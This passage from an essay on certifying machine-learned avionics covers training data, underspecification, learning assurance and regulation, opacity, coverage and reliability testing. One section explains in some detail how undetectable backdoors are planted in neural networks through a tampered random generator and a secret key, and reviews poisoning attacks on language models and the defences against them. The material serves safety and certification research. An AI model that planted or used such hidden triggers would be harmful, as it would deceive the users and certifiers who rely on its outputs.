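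The runway study sets narrower conditions. The runway must be fully visible, and the aircraft must be on the landing approach to only one runway. The developers removed training images that broke these conditions. They also put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images in the validation set.

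### Many models fit the same data

Even clean and well-traced data leave a lot undecided. Imagine a detector that uses just two features, converging edges ($x_1$) and painted threshold stripes ($x_2$), each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose a runway detector scores an image by adding $w_1$ if the runway edges are clear and $w_2$ if the painted stripes are visible. If every runway in the dataset has both features and every other image has neither, any two weights that add up to 1 will correctly score every runway 1 and every other image 0. A runway with clear edges and snow over the stripes will score $w_1$, which could be any number, and no number of further tests on runways with both features would reveal its value.

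D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. From early case counts, we can therefore estimate $\beta - 1/D$ but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ per day with $D = 10$ days gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$. The first epidemic eventually infects about 80% of the population and the second about 31%.

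They then looked for the same effect in trained networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test images but varied more than ten times as much on artificially pixelated ones. They found similar effects in networks for medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Those networks are small and old by today's standards, but the argument does not depend on their size.

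Written requirements can also be ambiguous, but a programmer who has to write the code for snow must choose what it does, and can ask for clarification. In training, the random seed may determine how the system handles snow without anyone noticing that there was a choice to make. Developers can close this gap by adding snowy runways to the data, but only if someone thinks to include them.

Developers also have to experiment to find good examples when the intended behaviour is less concrete than a box. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared ways of training older versions of the company's language model, Claude, to behave well. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar cases improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Training the model on a rather different task, advising people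 on their own ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. A certifier could not tell from a better test score whether the improvement would carry over to other situations.

### Learning assurance

Aviation's standards bodies made much the same diagnosis. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, which published a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarise the gap in current certification in three points. Machine learning starts from data instead of written knowledge, its low-level design does not trace directly to functional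 needs, and people cannot directly understand a complex trained model. The first two points follow from learning, and the third is about opacity. Bezzecchi and colleagues draw further concerns from the statement: gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, ordinary verification may miss that behaviour, and the conventional systems around a model must handle its uncertainty.

Under EASA's remedy, learning assurance, developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and handles new or disturbed inputs. The older method required a reason for each part of the design, but individual weights have no such reason, so learning assurance relies on evidence about the process that produced them and the results they give.

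*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, which EASA worked out with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending to code on the left and tests rising on the right. Learning assurance adds a second V, so the whole process forms a W. For a runway detector, the process would go roughly as follows.

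1. **Requirements management.** System engineers state what the detector must do, including the conditions it must handle and how often it may miss a runway.
2. **Data management.** The developers collect, label and process images according to those requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, they choose the candidate architectures, the measures of success, the method for selecting a model, and the software and hardware for training.
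4. **Model training.** They train models, compare them on the validation set, adjust and repeat until they have a single best one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run that model on the test set, which they have kept out of the training cycle. They estimate how well it will do on new images and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one that trained it.
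7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check the converted model's running time, memory use and accuracy.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They go back to the data to confirm that they used it correctly and that it is complete and representative enough.
9. **Requirements verification.** System engineers test the whole system against the requirements from the first step.

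The conversion in step 6 must not change what the model does. If the detector reports only scores above 0.5, for example, rounding a score from 0.501 to 0.499 makes it miss a runway. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of what the conversion has to preserve. The implementers receive a model description without the loss function and the learning rate, which they no longer need. The trained weights completely specify what they have to implement, so conventional methods apply again. The W thus restores traceability from the trained model down to the aircraft's computer, but not from the requirements to the weights, where evidence about data and performance has to take its place.

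Regulators disagree about how much of that evidence should concern the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard emphasises how developers build a model more than how well the finished model works. The FAA wants developers to set and meet requirements for the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

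An agency that certifies conventional software largely on process has good reason to treat learned software differently. Under DO-178C, someone must account for each line of code. Even a flawless training process leaves the individual weights unexplained, so it is weaker evidence about the product.

### How far the rules go

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, guides applicants until binding rules exist. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will at first reject learned components at design assurance levels A and B, and will accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, meaning on examples labelled with the correct answers. EASA does not lower the level because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

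The joint committee's draft standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, sets almost the same limits. Its first issue covers supervised models that stay fixed after training, up to Level C. If the hazard assessment requires a higher level, the manufacturer cannot use the standard. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. In October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December, and Tan (2026) also described it as a draft in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*.

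The cap at Level C works only if failures are classified correctly. Boeing rated MCAS failures "major", assuming that pilots would react quickly, and that rating would have fallen within the cap. A manufacturer could argue in the same way that a runway detector only advises the crew, who can look out of the window, even though in fog they may see nothing to check it against.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a step toward regulation, whereas a concept paper only gives guidance. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act, and it would apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists or works with people, and includes both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers. Avionics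 and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to other techniques, including reinforcement learning and generative AI.

The proposal keeps two of the earlier restrictions. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would not permit learning during operation. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. They would have to define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor performance in service. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to them by September. A second proposal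 will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA opened for comment from June to August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. In reinforcement learning, the developer specifies even less of the system's behaviour. The developer supplies only a score for the outcome, rather than a correct answer for each example, and the system finds its own way to a high score. If the score for a landing depends on how close the wheels touch down to the centreline but not on how hard they hit, nothing in the training favours a soft landing. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out reinforcement learning, and the committee behind it plans an analysis of the gaps for June 2027.

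### Learning in flight

The proposed rules still do not cover models that keep learning in service, and aviation has some experience of why such models are difficult. The X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the same movement of a control surface could have a large effect at one moment and almost none a minute later. One of the three aircraft had a controller that adjusted its own gains. It raised a gain until a small oscillation appeared, then held the gain near that level.

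In November 1967, after an electrical disturbance, that aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of a flight and entered a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the controller went into a sustained pitching oscillation that prevented it from reducing the gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The adaptive controller was one cause among several, and it had worked on dozens of earlier flights. Engineers had written its rule by hand, and the rule changed only a few gains.

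In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network on a modified F-15 fighter, hoping to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The network compared the aircraft's response with the response engineers wanted, added corrections to a conventional controller, and changed its own weights during the flight. Engineers simulated a failure by locking one of the movable tail surfaces in place. With the learning switched on, the pitch response generally improved, but the pilots' own corrections tended to feed a rolling oscillation.

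The stability margin in the heading-hold calculation was easy to check because the gains never changed. If the gains adapt, two flights at the same speed and altitude can have different gains because of what happened earlier, so a test no longer establishes how the aircraft will behave under those conditions. Calculating the margin separately at each moment is not enough, because an equation that would be stable if its coefficients stayed fixed can become unstable when they keep changing.

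Engineers can limit how far and how fast a gain moves, and for some adaptive rules they can prove stability under stated assumptions about the aircraft. They can also test the extremes when there are only one or two gains, but a network with thousands of changing weights has far too many extremes to test.

### A frozen model as ordinary software

Freezing the weights removes that problem, and some engineers think it removes most of the others. According to the slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. EUROCAE's page for the same committee describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but a frozen network can be repeatable. If it is, a test result stays valid until someone changes the model.

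The meaning of "correct" has changed. The slides also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting error, and Aravantinos and Diehl observe that one cannot expect a network to pass every test. A heading-hold program that turns the wrong way once has a defect that the developer must fix or justify, but a runway detector that misses one image in a thousand may still meet its requirement.

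Those misses can still cause harm even though they are repeatable. If the detector misses a certain runway in a certain evening light, it will miss it again whenever the same view returns. Duplicating hardware protects against faults that affect one unit at a time, but a second copy of the model, installed as a backup, will miss the runway too because identical networks make the same mistakes.

Repairs to a learned system are less precise than they were for MCAS. The developers of a runway detector would probably collect more images like those in which it missed a runway, then retrain it. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the new version may miss runways that the old one found, and the developers have to repeat the tests.

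These difficulties do not make learned behaviour impossible to certify. A reviewer could supply the missing requirements for the pump scorecard afterwards. The FAA has already agreed a way to approve, at Level D, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Conventional software at that level does not need its low-level requirements verified, so it matters little that a network has none.

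The runway detector falls between the scorecard and a system that nobody can specify. Nobody can write a general rule for finding a runway from pixels, but a person can mark the runway in a photograph, and surveyed coordinates provide an independent check. The certifier therefore has a right answer for each test image, but no rule that covers other images. Regulators are prepared to work with that up to Level C. Levels A and B would require much stronger grounds for trusting the detector on untested images, and neither a record of careful training nor the repeatability of a frozen model provides them.

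## Internals that resist inspection

Anyone with all the weights of a frozen network can calculate its answer to any input, even by hand, given enough time. This does not make the inspection premise true, because there are usually far too many inputs to work through.

### What full access leaves out

Philosophers of science met this problem in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for knowing the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible. Opacity in this sense depends on the observer. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, replies that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limits, which suggests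 that better training for reviewers would not remove it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues for reading Humphreys's opacity as a matter of degree, and *Opacity thought through* also calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three causes of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret, the people inspecting it may lack the technical skill to understand it, or the algorithm may work in a way and on a scale that do not suit human reasoning. A regulator can address the first two by demanding the weights and hiring engineers, but neither step solves the problem of scale.

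Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help identify what the certifier is still missing. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system as a whole follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data. Someone can have one without the others. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and a scientist who understands the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss the corrupted data.

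For heading hold, a certifier can have functional, structural and run transparency. For a frozen network, the certifier can log every number in a run, and the code is the same few operations repeated many times, but functional transparency is missing. Creel points out that an observer could trace thousands of neurons and predict how the network will classify an image without learning why the classification succeeds or how much each neuron contributed.

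Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel objects that speed isn't the obstacle, since even a simple calculation runs too fast to follow but is easy to understand afterwards. Creel adds that following one path through a program doesn't make the whole program transparent. This second point is the problem for a certifier, who has to approve a system for inputs that nobody has tried.

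### Full coverage of a five-unit network

Structural coverage was meant to help with untried inputs by exposing parts of a program that the tests had missed. It no longer helps when the program is a neural network, and we can see why in a network small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the heading-hold law with a network. One input is the heading error $e$, which is positive when the selected heading lies to the right. The other is the outside air temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius, which arrives in the same bundle of data. The output $y$ is the bank angle to command. For errors of up to 20 degrees either way, the requirement is $y = e$ at every temperature. After training, the network has five hidden units, each of which passes on a sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

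$$h_1=\max(0,e),\quad h_2=\max(0,-e)$$

$$h_3=\max(0,T+45),\quad h_4=\max(0,T+40),\quad h_5=\max(0,T+35)$$

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 4h_3 - 8h_4 + 4h_5$$

The testers run tests A and B. Nobody runs the case in the last row.

| Case | $e$ | $T$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_5$ | $y$ | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 10 | −50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Test B | −10 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 50 | −10 | −10 |
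| Untested | 0 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The program that runs this network is a short loop. It computes a unit's sum, checks whether the sum is positive, keeps it or replaces it with zero, and moves on to the next unit. Test A alone executes every statement and covers both outcomes of the check, because $h_1$ is on and the other units are off. The check contains only one condition, so Test A also meets the extra requirement at Level A, giving 100% structural coverage at the highest level of rigour.

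This arguably measures the loop and ignores the weights, which determine the behaviour. A stricter rule might require every unit to be on in at least one test and off in another. Tests A and B together satisfy that rule, and both outputs are exactly right, but they miss an error. At an air temperature of −40 degrees, which an airliner passes through on most climbs to cruising altitude, the network commands 20 degrees of right bank when the aircraft is already on the selected heading.

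If a programmer had written the same fault by hand, it would have been a branch that runs only between −45 and −35 degrees. Neither test enters that branch, so the coverage report would have shown it as not executed. In the network, test B activates all three units responsible for the fault, but their contributions cancel.

An even stricter measure would count combinations of on and off units. This would reveal the fault, because neither test has $h_3$ on while $h_4$ and $h_5$ are off. Only 12 combinations can occur in this network, and within each one the output is a simple linear formula, so a tester could check them all. With enough inputs, a network of 1,000 units can have as many as $2^{1000}$ combinations.

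Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, also argues that full coverage of real networks is too easy to reach and detects neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements and data. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, add that, according to earlier studies, covering neurons does not cover behaviour in the way that covering lines of code does. They consider it an open question what should count as enough testing.

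### Reviewing a file of numbers

A careful reviewer would spot the fault in the five-unit network by eye, because three of its units depend only on temperature and the requirement doesn't involve temperature. Training rarely separates inputs this clearly. In a larger network, most units mix many inputs and each later unit mixes the results again, so the reviewer would not find a group of units that depend only on temperature.

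The reviewer also cannot compare the weights with low-level requirements, because none exist. Cofer calls traceability objectives irrelevant here. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues write in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that requirements derived from a program's internal structure need a different approach for neural networks.

Reviewers of ordinary code could also see that nothing special happened between the tested points. A tester who can't read the network and has only tests A and B has no grounds for assuming anything about how it behaves at −40 degrees.

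Opacity also makes it harder to rely on backup systems. Engineers protect against software faults by adding a second, differently built version, and they can compare the two designs for shared weaknesses. With two trained networks, a reviewer can confirm that the training data and architectures differ, but not that the networks rely on different features of the input. Luettig and colleagues ask how anyone could ensure that two models differ in every respect that matters, and note that nobody has proved such independence can be maintained.

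### Intent, correctness and innocuity

If the old activities no longer work, a certifier can ask what they were meant to achieve. A working group that cooperates with NASA and the FAA has tried to answer this with three Overarching Properties that any approved system should have, however its makers demonstrate them. Luettig and colleagues quote the definitions. Intent means that the written description of the system's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from it. Correctness means that the implementation matches the description under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the description does not require "has no unacceptable impact".

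Judged this way, MCAS failed on intent, because the software apparently did what Boeing had written down. Opacity threatens innocuity most directly. To show innocuity, someone has to separate the parts of the implementation that the description requires from those it doesn't, then examine the second group. In the five-unit network, these are $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_5$. In a network where nearly every weight affects nearly every output, nobody knows how to separate the two groups.

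Forsberg and colleagues cite an earlier version in which the third property was acceptability, meaning informally that the product does not cause harm. Tests and service experience could provide evidence of that without anyone inspecting the product's internals. The newer wording is more useful to a certifier who wants to catch a fault before it causes harm, but applying it depends more on being able to inspect those internals.

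Luettig, Akhiat and Daw tried the properties on a working system called ADIMA, which identifies the device plugged into a port of an aircraft's computer. It measures how voltage changes with current and compares the curve with those of known devices. The devices were LEDs in four colours, for cabin lighting (Level D) and emergency lighting (Level A). If ADIMA misidentified another device as an LED and sent it commands, the result could be a fire, so the team rated that error catastrophic.

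ADIMA contains two small networks: a classifier that names the LED's colour and an autoencoder that acts as a monitor. The autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar curves well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that the device is not a normal LED. The team trained both networks on 20 LEDs of each colour, measuring each LED 20 times.

The classifier scored perfectly on the training and validation data, and was right 83.3% of the time on LEDs that the team had artificially aged. When the team connected motors or left the port empty, it was wrong every time, and mostly assigned 100% probability to its wrong answer. The autoencoder flagged both cases, so the system as a whole could reject them.

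The team then wrote out the argument that ADIMA has the three properties and looked for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step if left unanswered. They could not show that the list of operating conditions was complete or that the data represented those conditions well. There is no guideline for listing all the devices that might turn up by mistake, and no measure of when there is enough test data. For innocuity, the team tested the network's stability against noise, analysed its sensitivity to each input and examined all the outliers, but remained unsure whether they had covered every source of unintended behaviour.

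The failure on motors is only partly due to opacity. The classifier's outputs were probabilities for the LED colours, so it had to pick a colour, and a reviewer could have predicted that from the design without reading the weights. The innocuity defeater is better evidence of opacity, because the networks' own developers had to resort to indirect checks even though the networks were tiny. One had hidden layers of five, two and five units.

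EASA's guidance did not close this gap for the team. They judged its explainability objectives not applicable because ADIMA never interacts with the flight crew. A reviewer looking for a function that shouldn't exist needs a different kind of explanation from a pilot deciding whether to trust a recommendation.

### A backdoor that efficient inspection cannot find

Nobody yet knows how to read large networks, though interpretability researchers hope to change that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, some networks have a limit on inspection that better methods cannot remove.

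A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a key change a model's output. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could then charge applicants to learn which last digits of the requested amount to change so that the model approves their loan.

Their simpler construction works for any classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a routine that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and overrides the answer if it does. Without the secret key, no efficient method can find an input that triggers the override, so testing will not expose it. A reviewer who reads the model could still find the routine, because the trainer has not disguised it, and a signature checker would look suspicious in a loan model.

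The stronger construction survives reading. It uses a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input $x$ by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of its entries multiplied by those of $x$, and $b_i$ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly but tampers with the random number generator. It picks a secret list $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum (the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81 and that of 216 degrees is −0.81), so the classification flips.

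Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A second construction, for a one-layer network with the same kind of units as the heading-hold example, relies on a different assumption.

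Undetectable backdoors limit what can be proved about robustness, the property that no small change to an input flips the answer. Suppose a training method reliably produced robust networks, and a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A sound and efficient checker would have to reject the backdoored networks. If it approved a reasonable share of the honest ones, it would distinguish the two, which no efficient test can do when the backdoor is undetectable. The checker would therefore have to reject nearly all the honest networks too.

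The result requires a trainer who sets out to deceive. It gives no reason to think that a team training a runway detector in good faith would produce such a backdoor by accident. The version that stays hidden even when someone inspects the network's internals covers only networks with a single hidden layer on top of random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Most networks are trained further after their random start, and the paper leaves open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training.

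### Later replies

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor gave its planter no real advantage, since someone without the key could efficiently find changes to the input that worked at least as well. Their own construction covers many-layered networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The key holder can then take any input and produce a distant one to which the network gives almost the same output. Even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell the backdoored network from one without a backdoor.

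The reason is that honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs of inputs too, and the planter knows where to find them. The theorem therefore also applies to models trained in good faith, some of which have odd behaviour that no efficient search will find. This is less alarming for safety than for security, because ordinary use amounts to an unsophisticated search, so an aircraft should almost never come across such a pair by chance.

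Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study defences that don't require finding the backdoor in advance. The defender waits until a particular input arrives and then decides whether it is a trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. An efficient defence exists whenever the models come from an efficiently learnable class, meaning that an algorithm can reconstruct any member from a reasonable number of examples. For general circuits of polynomial size there is no efficient defence, again under cryptographic assumptions. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the negative result is the more worrying one for them.

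Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs without detecting them. For example, a program might add numbers (modulo some fixed $n$) but give wrong answers for a few secretly chosen pairs. Instead of asking for $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and has the program add the two results. Each question looks random, so the attacker can't target it, and a majority vote over several rounds removes most of the remaining errors. This works if the true answers follow a simple enough rule, such as a nearly linear one. But there is no obvious way to split a photograph of a runway into random photographs whose answers add up to the right one.

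In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an outsider who can corrupt only the labels in the training data. If a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack also fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When reconstructing the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither attacker nor defender did better than chance.

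This is somewhat reassuring for a manufacturer that buys its data and trains its own models, but much less so for one that buys a finished model, because the supplier controls the weights and the random numbers. Even the first manufacturer would need labelled examples of the trigger, which a certifier who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

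### Checking a property without understanding it

People often rely on things they can't explain, and regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. Formal verification can prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a range, even if nobody understands the weights. Cofer points out that Level D already treats software as a black box. On this view, opacity is an inconvenience, and a certifier should ask for proofs and measurements instead of explanations.

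However, someone has to choose which property to verify. A verifier could prove that the five-unit network never banks left when the selected heading lies to the right. That proof would be correct but would not reveal the fault. Checking that the network commands no bank when the aircraft is on the selected heading would expose it at once. Cofer describes a similar case, in which a collision-avoidance network passed one check by always turning away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. It failed another because it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

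For some systems, though, the choice is easy. The requirement for the five-unit network gives the right answer for every input, so a proof that $y$ stays within half a degree of $e$ at all temperatures would rule out even surprises nobody had imagined. The obfuscated heading-hold code is similar. If headings and bank angles arrived in whole degrees, with bank limited to 60 degrees either way, there would be about 15.7 million combinations, and a laptop could check the code's output for each one against the requirement. The tester would only have to confirm that the code kept nothing in memory between runs and had no access to other data, such as the date. This is easier to confirm for a simple frozen network than for tangled code, because the short program that runs the network shows what goes in and that nothing is stored.

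Opacity is therefore a serious obstacle to certification only when the requirements don't settle the right answer for each input, or when there are too many inputs to check. Both are true of a runway detector. Forsberg and colleagues use images of 512 by 512 pixels as an example, and the number of possible images of that size has almost two million digits. The certifier has to list properties and can prove or measure each one, but needs some reason to think the list is long enough. Reading the code used to provide that reason, because a reviewer could find things nobody had thought to ask about.

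Without a way to inspect a model's internals, finding its flaws depends partly on luck. When the ADIMA team tested the effect of temperature, their measurements happened to include a different type of green LED whose electrical curve looked like a blue one's. The autoencoder, meant to catch unfamiliar devices, failed to flag it.

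## What testing from the outside can show

A certifier who can neither trace a network's weights to requirements nor interpret them can still test how the network behaves. Testers can run it many times, count the failures, and calculate a statistical upper bound on its failure rate. Regulators already rely heavily on this kind of evidence when they license pilots and approve medicines. Whether this evidence is enough for a learned system depends mainly on how rare its failures have to be.

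### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate $p$ would complete it with probability $1-C$ at most. Setting $(1-p)^n = 1-C$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

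At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is about −3. For small $p$ the bottom is about $-p$, so $n$ is roughly $3/p$. To claim that a runway detector misses fewer than 1 runway in 100, testers need 299 images without a miss. If they allow one miss, they need about $4.7/p$ images.

The same formula applies to hours of operation. The FAA's limit for major failures is one in 100,000 hours. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years on one unit or about four months on 100 units. The limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, and supporting it takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one unit. Rushby's figure of 114,000 years is how long one unit takes to accumulate a billion hours, and a failure-free run of that length would give only 63% confidence that the limit is met.

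### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) examines several ways around this problem. Its target is a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's limit. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one unit or 114 years with 10,000 units.

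Testers can extrapolate from how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs, but the projected testing time can be impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs were gone, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reports similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing finds frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are rare. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

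Another idea is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails once in a million runs, they run once a second, and their failures are independent, the probability that two fail together is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Independence is too hard to test, because a joint failure that happens once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

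Testing can run much faster than real use if a system acts rarely. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests run no faster than real use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

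### What prior belief adds

The 95% in the formula describes the test: a system with failure rate $p$ would pass it at most one time in 20. A certifier would rather know how likely this particular system is to fail. Bayesian methods answer that question by starting from what an observer already believes and updating it with the test results. For a system that has run $t_0$ hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini derive

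$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ represent the prior belief. For an observer with no opinion at all, this becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion.

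Prior belief can therefore greatly affect the result. If $a$ is 1, $b$ acts as a number of failure-free hours that the observer assumes before the test. Suppose an observer initially gives the system an even chance of lasting a million hours. After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, the observer gives it an even chance of lasting another 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief, so the observer needs good grounds for that belief.

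A manufacturer's record gives limited grounds for trusting its next system. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced $n$ sufficiently reliable systems in $n$ attempts, and an observer who had no earlier opinion of it. They put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure.

For a simple program, reading and proof can justify the much stronger belief that it contains no faults. Littlewood and Strigini gave this "probability of perfection" more weight in 2011. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that the heading-hold software is perfect, and thinks that any fault would cause a failure about every 1,000 hours. A test of 5,000 hours without failure reduces the reviewer's doubt from 1% to about 0.007%. The same test would hardly reduce a suspicion of a fault that appears once in a million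 hours, so the reviewer must rule out such a fault by reading the code.

A runway detector does not qualify for that kind of credit, because its developers expect some errors and reading its weights would not rule out a rare fault. A certifier therefore has much less reason to credit it with hours in advance, even though this is where testing most needs other evidence to support it.

### What the formula takes for granted

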